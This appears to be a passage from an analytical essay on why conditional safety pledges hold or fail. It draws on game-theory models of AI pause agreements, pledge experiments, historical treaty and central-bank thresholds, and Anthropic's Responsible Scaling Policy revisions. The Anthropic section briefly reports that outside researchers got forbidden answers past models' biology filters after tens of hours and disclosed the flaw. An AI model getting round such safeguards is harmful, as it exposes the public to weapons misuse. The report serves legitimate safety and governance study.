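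Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their newest models for a fixed time. Hiding lets a firm that breaks mutual restraint build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Response time is also central to another model, which adds inspections and an explicit agreement.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower that agree to pause AI development. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond, which leaves the other with 0.6. Inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so they catch a cheat within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they catch it in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

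m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

If a country has 12 months to respond, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in that time. But neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. At Gan's prices, this limits m to about 0.056, so the agreement holds only if countries have at least 6.9 months to respond.

Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the later a follower cheats, the faster it can catch up with the leader's paused models. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the two countries cannot sustain the pause, although the danger is the same and neither has learned anything. Both could have predicted this at signing, which by the tests in the previous section points to time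 inconsistency rather than learning.

The agreement lasts until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, and fails from the start if they cost twice as much. These dates are illustrative, because Gan assumed the payoffs and the inspection cost. He also assumed that overtaking the leader's paused models is valuable in itself. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheats from the beginning passes the leader for a while, but the leader still reaches the final capability level first. If only that final level mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

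Some rivals are more likely to cheat than others. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back until it catches up. A hostile state that is close behind is willing to cut corners because that gives it a chance of winning. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. The leader therefore has most to fear from a hostile rival just behind it, and most needs that rival's restraint before it pauses.

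One possible response is to compensate the laggard for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a pact can sometimes enforce itself if the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for dominance are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when one side could break out.

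The benefit of restraint also depends on how many developers take part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) simulates three competing companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend this to 69 months, while restraint by one company achieves much less. This supports the reasoning behind competitor clauses.

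A sincere developer may also promise more than it can deliver. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator that promises to limit both monthly risk and delay. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model's risk would be about 57 times the cap without protection, and a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would need at least 17.2 months to bring the risk under the cap. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Pledges to add safeguards before proceeding face the same uncertainty, and a company that underestimates the work may break a promise it meant to keep.

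### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people the same payoffs per round as in Han and colleagues' main example. They analysed data from 338 online participants, who raced in pairs, each playing a company. Safe work moved a player one step and unsafe work one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 experimental currency units, but each unsafe choice raised the winner's chance of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

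The researchers had predicted that players would work more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. This result conflicts with standard game theory, which predicts that players in this game will start with unsafe work at 60% and safe work at 90%. Players' general willingness to take risks also did not predict their choices.

The players did respond to each other. In a level race, a player who had just worked safely had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe work if the rival had just worked unsafely. Players who fell behind also took more risks. These patterns fit Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which each firm's restraint depends on the other's. But they come from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they do not show cause and effect. Players also could not make promises, so the experiment tests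 the race in Han and colleagues' model but not the pledge.

### Known and unknown danger thresholds

Climate researchers have studied groups that must cooperate to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty can enforce itself if crossing the threshold would be disastrous and countries know where it lies. Each country then knows that failing to contribute could cause the disaster, so it has a selfish reason to keep its word.

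Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment with groups of ten students. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip contributed, but lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Students could first propose a group total and pledge their own contributions, but neither was binding.

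Suppose every student gives 15 chips, which is just enough. A student who holds back a €1 chip saves €0.95 after losing the €0.05 return, but then loses €15. No one gains by cheating, so the only difficulty is agreeing on who gives what. In another treatment, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. One more chip then lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who gives it. With the €0.05 return, that student gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The group gets back €2, so it would gain if everyone gave, but each student does better by holding back.

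Barrett and Dannenberg found that the students behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. When the students knew the threshold, collective action to avoid the danger was "virtually assured", even if they were unsure how much they would lose by crossing it. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups' behaviour changed sharply around the amount of uncertainty at which theory predicts failure. With the 2012 payoffs, cooperation should begin to fail once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips.

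Uncertainty about the threshold also affected whether people kept their promises. In these and similar experiments, groups that knew the threshold mostly contributed what they had pledged. Groups that did not know the threshold pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged. They did worst when they did not even know how likely each possible threshold was, although early signals of willingness to contribute helped. An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this research.

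AI developers are more like the groups that did not know the odds, because nobody can say how capable a model has to be before it causes a catastrophe. A developer can write a precise threshold into its policy, but the developer chooses that threshold itself, and crossing it does not automatically cause a loss. The experiments suggest that such a threshold will deter less than a known danger would, unless the developer would lose something else by crossing it.

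AI is also harder than the climate game because if a single developer releases a dangerous model, the others cannot make up for it by being more careful. The students needed only a total of 150 chips, so generous members could make up for selfish ones.

### Do pledges change what people do?

Under the Paris climate agreement, countries set their own targets and review each other's progress, much as AI developers publish frameworks that others can comment on. Barrett (2015) noted that such a review is "cheap talk", which in theory should not affect behaviour, although earlier experiments had shown that people care about social feedback. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this in a game in which players chose a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed. In the review, players could express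 approval or disapproval of each other's pledges and contributions. The review affected targets and pledges more than contributions, and any increase in contributions was relatively small.

Personal promises can increase cooperation. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg paired volunteers and let player A either take $5 for each of them or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had chosen not to roll or had rolled badly. When B could not send a message, 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could first write to A, 67% did, and more of the As trusted them. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations they have raised.

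This is encouraging, because an outsider who sees a developer continue also struggles to tell whether it broke its promise or honestly judged the model safe. But player B made a promise to one person, whom only B could help. In the pledge-and-review game, each player could blame the group or expect others to contribute, and the promise had less effect. A developer's pledge to the whole public seems closer to that game.

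A promise that is both conditional and binding removes much of the need for guilt. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels had volunteers with different costs and benefits negotiate contributions to a public good. Depending on the rules, the volunteers negotiated a single commitment that would apply equally to everyone, individual pledges, or a package tailored to each member. The uniform commitment led to the most cooperation, whether or not the experimenters enforced the agreements, and enforcement increased cooperation most under that rule. If the lowest proposal binds everyone, a member can safely propose a high figure because it takes effect only if the others match it. A competitor clause offers similar protection, but without enforcement each developer still has to trust the others to do as they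 agreed.

### The political price of backing down

Audience costs, the penalties that Lohmann thought could make promises bind, are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect to be punished tend to avoid promises they might break. Michael Tomz dealt with this problem in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by assigning broken threats at random. He asked 1,127 American adults to judge a president's response to a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, while others read that he threatened to send troops and then did not. The invader succeeded in both cases, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. Many of those who disapproved said he had damaged the country's reputation.

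In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave some respondents a scenario in which the president explained that he had changed course because of new information. This explanation greatly reduced disapproval, while the president's party had a much smaller effect. The respondents' reaction was sensible, but they had no way to check whether the information was real or important enough to justify the change.

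AI developers can nearly always cite new information of some kind. In the worked example, a developer that thought its rival equally likely to stop or continue needed a penalty of at least 21 to keep its promise. Suppose the penalty for an unexplained breach is 30, but a plausible explanation cuts it by two thirds. That leaves a penalty of 10, so the developer breaks its promise.

Citing new evidence should work less well as an excuse if the audience learns to expect it. A legislator who knows that a company can always cite new evidence has reason to ask what the evidence is and to discount claims that nobody else can check. The survey did not test this, because each respondent judged only one decision. Its results therefore probably apply better to the first time a developer backs down than to later times.

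### From volunteers to governments and boards

Experiments with students and survey respondents can show that a mechanism exists. An experimenter can vary whether a threshold is known while holding other features fixed. If students with a few euros at stake cooperate when the threshold is known, uncertainty about it is a plausible reason why governments fail to cooperate. The experiments cannot show how large the effect would be in a company that stands to lose billions by pausing.

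Several differences probably make real pledges weaker than those in the laboratory. Charness and Dufwenberg's players made their own promises and kept or broke them within the same session. A company's promise may fall due years later, under executives who did not make it, have duties to investors, and may feel little guilt about breaking it. But companies and governments deal with each other for years and employ people to watch for broken agreements, so they have more reason than an anonymous player to protect their reputations. The experiments described here don't show which set of differences matters more.

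Tomz's survey respondents learned in a few sentences that the president had made a threat and not carried it out. Voters may hear about a breach of a safety framework only as a technical dispute over test results. Neither survey looked separately at employees, customers and officials, who are more likely to notice a breach. These people may be harder to satisfy with a vague reference to new information, but many also depend on the company for their income or for access to its models.

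Most of the experiments also leave out the delay that defines time inconsistency. Players usually act almost immediately after pledging, before the promise becomes harder to keep. None of the laboratory games lets players rewrite a pledge after others have relied on it, or judge whether the condition of their own pledge has been met, as AI developers can.

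## Threshold pledges outside AI and what happened when they came due

Governments and central banks have made threshold pledges that, unlike those in the laboratory games, involved delays and could be rewritten. Five of them, on interest rates, greenhouse gases, battleships, landmines and budget deficits, are well documented. They are not a random sample, and they are well known partly because they came under strain, so they can show how threshold pledges hold or fail but not how often.

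### Unemployment thresholds for interest rates

In August 2013, Bank Rate, the Bank of England's official interest rate, was 0.5%, which left little room to cut it. The Bank could still encourage spending by convincing people that the rate would stay low. Such a promise is open to time inconsistency because low rates suit a weak economy, but once spending recovers, the central bank may want to raise them early to restrain inflation. Economists therefore distinguish a forecast of what a central bank will probably do from a commitment. The forecast is known as "Delphic" guidance, according to the think tank Brookings, and the commitment as "Odyssean" guidance, after Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast.

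The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) sets out the exact terms. The nine-member Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the Bank's interest rate, intended not to raise it at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Any of three "knockouts" would end the promise sooner. The first would apply if the Committee judged that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher, against a target of 2%. The second would apply if the public's expectations of medium-term inflation drifted away from the target. The third would apply if the Financial Policy Committee, a separate body within the Bank, found that low rates threatened financial stability in a way regulators could not contain.

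The knockouts were escape clauses, and fairly good ones by the standards of the trade models. All three concerned harm that low rates might do, and the Bank said it would publish any finding by the Financial Policy Committee. But the Monetary Policy Committee judged its own inflation forecast, and Governor Mark Carney chaired both committees.

The Bank called 7% a "threshold" rather than a "trigger" because reaching it would lead the Committee to reconsider the rate but would not oblige it to act. The Bank's restraint ended at the threshold, whereas a developer's restraint under an AI safety framework begins there.

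Unemployment was 7.8% when the Bank made the promise, and City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* estimated that reaching 7% would take about 750,000 more jobs. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) gave about even odds of reaching 7% before its forecast ended in 2016. Unemployment had already fallen to 7.1% in the three months to November 2013, and it was 6.9% in the three months to February 2014.

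The Committee replaced the guidance just before the threshold was reached. In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), it estimated that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP. The Committee aimed to use this up over two to three years and, when it raised rates, to do so gradually, to a level well below the 5% average from before the financial crisis. The old promise lapsed that spring. The *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) noted that financial markets hardly reacted to the change.

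Bank Rate stayed at 0.5% until August 2016, when the Bank cut it to 0.25%, and it returned to 0.5% in November 2017 (Jones, 2018, *Bank of England raises Bank Rate to 0.75%*). It first rose above 0.5% in August 2018 (Bank of England, 2018, *Monetary Policy Committee voted unanimously to raise Bank Rate to 0.75%*). The Bank formally kept its promise, since it did not raise rates before unemployment reached 7%. But the threshold was a poor guide to when rates would rise, and anyone who took 7% as a sign that higher rates were near would have been wrong by more than three years.

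The Committee had reasonable grounds for choosing unemployment. Statisticians rarely revise the figure much, it is less volatile than some alternatives, and most people understand it. But the Committee had expected output per worker to recover along with the economy. It did not, so firms met rising demand by hiring, and unemployment fell quickly. More people also wanted work than the Bank had assumed. In *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, Carney (2014) concluded that "there was more slack in the first place".

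In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve (2012) also set a threshold. It said it expected to keep its interest rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5% and longer-term inflation expectations stayed anchored. A year later it said the rate would probably stay there "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped the threshold and said its intentions had not changed. It did not raise the rate until December 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2015), when unemployment was 5.0% (Calculated Risk, 2015).

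Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, explained in *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014) why the Fed dropped its 6.5% unemployment threshold. She said that while unemployment was above 6.5%, the Fed could be sure the economy was far from full employment, but closer to that point it had to consider many indicators. Easy capability tests are likewise of little use for judging a model near its threshold.

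Both central banks' reputations suffered somewhat. Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of the Fed's rate-setting committee, voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the credibility of the promise to bring inflation back up to 2%. In Britain, analysts called the revised guidance confusing (Johnstone 2014, *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*). In June 2014 the member of parliament Pat McFadden compared the Bank of England to an "unreliable boyfriend" (BBC, *MP likens Bank of England to 'unreliable boyfriend'*). Carney replied that businesses had understood the original guidance and hired and invested because of it. In September he wrote that the Committee had "committed not even to consider" raising interest rates while unemployment was above 7%, but he described its later guidance as "an expectation, not a promise".

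These episodes are weak evidence that central banks keep promises they have reason to break, because neither bank had much reason to raise rates early. British inflation was 2% in December 2013 and 1.6% the following March, and American inflation was also below target.

The Bank of Canada faced a harder test, described in *Extraordinary Forward Guidance in Canada During the Pandemic* (Sutherland, 2026). In July 2020 it promised to hold its interest rate at the minimum until the economy had used up its slack and could sustain 2% inflation, which it expected to take until 2023. As the recovery sped up, it brought that date forward twice, declared in January 2022 that the economy had met the condition, and raised its rate in March. Some economists blame central banks for keeping such promises too long while inflation rose. Sutherland, who works for the Bank of Canada, argues that it balanced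 its promise against its inflation target relatively well. It could do so because the promise depended on its own estimate of slack, which it could revise. An AI developer with the same freedom to revise its estimates could delay the date on which its pledge falls due.

### The European Union's offer of a 30% cut

In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately according to their responsibilities and capabilities. They did not define "comparable" or "adequately", and left themselves to judge both.

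The offer came due at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, which ended without a binding treaty. The United States offered to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level, or about 4% below 1990. Canada adopted the same target. Japan offered 25% below 1990, but only if all the major economies joined an ambitious agreement. Australia offered 5% without conditions and up to 25% if others did enough. Several governments were thus prepared to do more if others did, but none of these offers triggered the others, which is the bad equilibrium that competitor clauses allow.

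The EU kept its target at 20% instead of moving to 30%. By then the recession had made both targets cheaper. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that a 20% cut would cost €48 billion a year by 2020, down from an earlier estimate of €70 billion, and that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion. That year the British, French and German environment ministers publicly argued for moving to 30% anyway, but Poland and other governments resisted. The EU repeated its conditional offer in 2012, when countries extended the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty.

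The American figures alone gave the EU good grounds for saying that others had not met its condition, so it did not break its pledge. It also gave up little, since it never had to make the deeper cut. But the wording was so loose that the EU could have defended the opposite judgment almost as easily, and a government that wanted to avoid the 30% target would have behaved the same way. Emissions from the 27 member states were about 24% below 1990 levels in 2019 and about 31% below in 2020, when the pandemic reduced them sharply. The conditional part of the pledge seems to have contributed little to these reductions.

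The EU's offer added restraint, whereas AI developers' competitor clauses remove it. Both raise much the same problem of judging whether rivals' efforts are comparable, but climate pledges are easier to compare because governments publish their emissions and express their targets as percentages. Safety frameworks use different thresholds, tests and safeguards, and there is no agreed way to convert one company's into another's.

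### Battleships and the rival outside the treaty

Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the conference that January and Italy refused to sign, so the signatories risked limiting their own fleets while Japan built larger ships. They included two clauses in the treaty to address this risk from competitors.

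The gun limit would rise from 14 to 16 inches if any country that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose without anyone having to find out what guns Japan was making.

The tonnage clause required more judgment. A signatory could exceed 35,000 tons if an outside power built or acquired a ship above the limits, but it first had to notify the other signatories and consult them on keeping the departure as small as possible. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was not building larger ships. Japan refused, and the three governments took the refusal as sufficient reason to invoke the clause. In June they signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

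Their suspicion was correct. In November 1937 Japan had secretly begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, which the signatories could not have matched even under the relaxed limits.

Britain had to act before Japan answered, so it bore most of the burden of keeping the pledge while its condition was unsettled. British shipbuilders had to order guns before the 1937 deadline for Japan's answer to have the new *King George V* battleships ready on time, so the ships received 14-inch guns. The United States was working to a later schedule and changed its *North Carolina* class to 16-inch guns after the limit rose, although designers had planned the ships' armour to withstand 14-inch shells.

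This is the closest of the five cases to a safety framework with a competitor clause. A few rivals were racing to build a weapon, one of them rejected the limits, and the others could not see what it was building. The naval clauses were stronger than the short wording Karnofsky suggested for AI companies, because the signatories had to consult each other before using the tonnage clause, and using it replaced one limit with a higher one instead of ending all limits. Battleships also take years to build and are hard to hide completely, whereas a developer could finish a training run before a rival had time to ask about it.

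### Landmines on Russia's border

The mine ban treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, has no threshold above which its members may use anti-personnel mines, and they promise never to do so "under any circumstances". The conditions are in the rules for leaving. A member must give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. If it is fighting a war when the six months end, which is when it would most want to leave, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over.

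Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. In March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. Finland announced in April that it also intended to leave. All five parliaments approved. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. All five countries could leave lawfully because none was at war.

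Ukraine could not withdraw because it was at war. In July 2025 it declared instead that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the threat did not lead every neighbour to leave.

Keeping the pledge for years made leaving it more expensive. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines after it joined in 2012 and would have to buy or make new ones. Campaigners and other members also criticized the five governments, fearing that the withdrawals would weaken the ban elsewhere.

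The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty look more like a response to new information about the danger, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine provided, than like giving in to a foreseeable temptation. But they were partly foreseeable. Finland and Poland knew when they joined in 2012 that Russia had not, and Finland had stayed out for years because it relied on mines to defend its long border. The risk of a Russian attack was the obvious circumstance in which they would regret joining.

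A developer that weakens its framework shortly before a model reaches a threshold resembles the five countries that left the mine treaty while leaving was still allowed. A ban on withdrawing during an emergency therefore protects a pledge only if the parties do not see the emergency coming, and AI developers usually do, because they can watch their models' test scores rise. But leaving the mine treaty did not create a danger on the scale that AI pledges are meant to prevent, because mines mainly help a defender hold ground and a government can later remove them or stop laying them.

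### France, Germany and the 3% deficit limit

Countries that share the euro promised to keep their budget deficits to 3% of GDP or less. Germany had pressed its partners for a way to enforce the limit, and in 1997 they adopted the Stability and Growth Pact. If a country exceeded the limit and failed to reduce its deficit, the EU's finance ministers could order it to act and then demand a deposit of up to 0.5% of its GDP a year. After two years the deposit would normally become a fine. The pact excused a deficit caused by a severe recession, which normally meant a fall in output of at least 2% in a year.

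France and Germany both exceeded the 3% deficit limit in 2002, and their deficits were about 4% in 2003. Neither had suffered a recession close to the required size. In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to sanctions. The ministers did not reach the majority needed, so they put the procedure on hold and accepted promises from both governments to bring their deficits under 3% by 2005. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own.

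The Commission sued over the ministers' decision to replace the pact's procedure with their own, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled that decision but did not order them to impose sanctions. In 2005 governments revised the pact to allow longer deadlines and more grounds for excusing a deficit. Germany's deficit was still above 3% of GDP that year. Neither Germany nor France paid a deposit, which for Germany could have exceeded €10 billion a year. The episode mainly weakened the pact, because every later government knew that the limit was negotiable. In 2016 the ministers found that Portugal and Spain had not done enough to correct their deficits, and set both fines at zero.

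This was a plain breach followed by a revision. The condition was a published figure that anyone could compare with the limit, and the pact provided for penalties large enough to matter. The pact failed because the ministers who had to impose the penalties were colleagues of the offenders and might face the same procedure themselves. Industry bodies in which AI developers judge one another's compliance would have the same weakness.

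The deficit rules also produced a case of non-declaration. Greece adopted the euro in 2001 on the basis of its reported figures, but revised statistics in 2004 showed that its deficit had been above 3% every year since 1997. The 3% limit was precise, but each government reported its own deficit. An AI developer that tests its own models is closer to Greece than to France or Germany, whose statistics nobody seriously disputed.

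### What kind of failure each case was

The four questions for telling learning from time inconsistency give different answers across the cases.

| Pledge | Did new information concern the danger or purpose? | Could the pledger foresee it? | When did the change come? | Who approved it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and US interest rates | Yes, unemployment measured slack worse than expected | Partly, since the Bank of England had warned that productivity was uncertain | Just before the threshold | The committee that made the pledge, with published reasons | Revision |
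| EU 30% cut | No, it concerned other countries' efforts | Yes | When the conference ended | EU governments | Condition judged not met |
| Naval limits | No, it concerned a rival | Yes, and the treaty provided for it | At the deadline, and after Japan's refusal | Three signatories, after consultation | Escape clause used, then revision |
| Mine ban | Yes, the risk of invasion had grown | Partly | Before any war on their territory | National parliaments | Withdrawal |
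| Deficit limit | No, only the cost of keeping to it | Yes | As sanctions drew near | Finance ministers, many with similar interests | Breach, then revision |

The timing of a change does little to show whether it was justified, because most changes came as the pledge was about to bind, including those with good reasons behind them. Who approved the change is also an imperfect guide. Parliaments voted to withdraw from the mine ban after open debate, but their members shared their governments' interest in national defence. The kind of new information behind the change is more useful. The deficit case was the only one in which that information concerned nothing but the cost of compliance, and it was also the only outright breach.

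### How often states keep or leave agreements

Systematic counts suggest that formal withdrawal is rare. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted about 1,550 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations since 1945. That is fewer than one withdrawal for every three treaties over about sixty years, even though many treaties have dozens of members. *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations over a slightly longer period.

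These rates are weak evidence of how pledges hold up under strain, because they include the many agreements that never required a member to do anything costly. Military alliances are a better comparison. A defence pact is an if-then commitment to fight if someone attacks an ally, and researchers have counted what allies did when war came. Alan Sabrosky (1980) found that allies fought alongside each other only 27% of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked the specific terms of each treaty and found that states kept about three quarters of their commitments in wars up to 1944. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the count to 2003 and found a rate of about 50% overall, but 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards.

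The differences between these studies show how much a compliance rate depends on what counts as the promise. Alliance figures also understate reliability, because attackers have reason to choose victims whose allies look unreliable, and the figures leave out promises that were credible enough to prevent a war. This bias should affect AI thresholds less, since they come due when models improve, whether or not the developer looks reliable. But alliances are binding treaties that governments train their forces to carry out, while most AI pledges are voluntary.

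High compliance may also mean that an agreement requires little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument, observing that states often sign treaties requiring only modest departures from what they would have done anyway. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found consistent benefits only in trade and finance. Most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework, but doing so required little of them, so that record is a poor basis for predicting whether they would stop work on a valuable model.

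## How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed as its thresholds came near

How a company changes its safety framework as a threshold approaches is a better test of its commitment than whether it publishes one. Anthropic has left the fullest record of such changes because it logs revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, and the person who had led the rewrite publicly debated the change with people who felt misled.

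### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It was organised around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which matched a set of safeguards to the models that needed them. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to models that could, for example, help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and planned to fill them in as it learned more.

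Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the relevant level. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this central commitment, which appeared in bold on the second page of the pledge.

The first version of the pledge had a very narrow escape clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it. A competitor that merely kept building models would not have met that condition.

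### Three amendments before the first threshold

Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the policy more flexible. The change log in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes. Version 2.0 replaced Anthropic's promise to run tests specified in advance and approved by its board with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin because it thought the science of testing could not support a precise figure, and it raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, previously a threshold that triggered stricter safeguards, became a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and it promised written reports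 on capabilities and safeguards, with input from outside experts.

These changes had reasonable explanations, but together they left more to the company's judgment. An outsider can more easily check whether a model passed a named test than whether a company's argument is good enough.

Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR had proposed similar wording for a clause about competitors.

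In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

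The same version removed Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Under that commitment, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 when it reached ASL-3, which it did in May 2025, less than two months after the change. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups and that it made more sense to review all its thresholds at each upgrade. That may be right, but the change also allowed the company to reach ASL-3 without having settled what would next require it to stop.

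Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed the security that ASL-3 required. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the people it had to stop from stealing a model, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of amateurs using a model without safeguards, and that amateurs were more likely to bypass the safeguards than to steal the weights.

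### A pledge that Anthropic carried out

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. It could not show that its newest models had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but it could no longer make a good enough case that they had not, so it acted as if they had. It could have called the results inconclusive and done nothing, so this was an instance of a developer keeping a conditional pledge.

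The pledge also seems to have changed what Anthropic did beforehand. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with much of the company's progress against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers. Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He says researchers built classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous biology, partly because the policy demanded robustness. Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and partners' platforms, handle complaints about blocked harmless questions, and decide which customers to exempt. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal only some teams would have prioritised this work, and the defences would have been weak. He is less sure that the result justified all the effort.

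People disagree about how strong the safeguards are. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated in the comments on Karnofsky's post that getting a forbidden answer out of almost any model would take about ten hours' work, which would hardly slow down a serious weapon builder. His example concerned chemical weapons, which Anthropic had excluded from these protections. But the people behind the example said they later got past the biology filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and reported the flaw, which Anthropic then fixed. Habryka acknowledged that he might be wrong.

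The security half of the standard is less credible. Karnofsky reports that some employees thought ASL-3 required preventing even trusted technical staff from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower bar, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without its most prominent new security measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The May amendment adopted the lower bar just as the promise fell due.

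Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost to the business and without having to pause. This is good evidence that a developer will add safeguards it can afford, but weak evidence about what it will do when it can comply only by stopping.

### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

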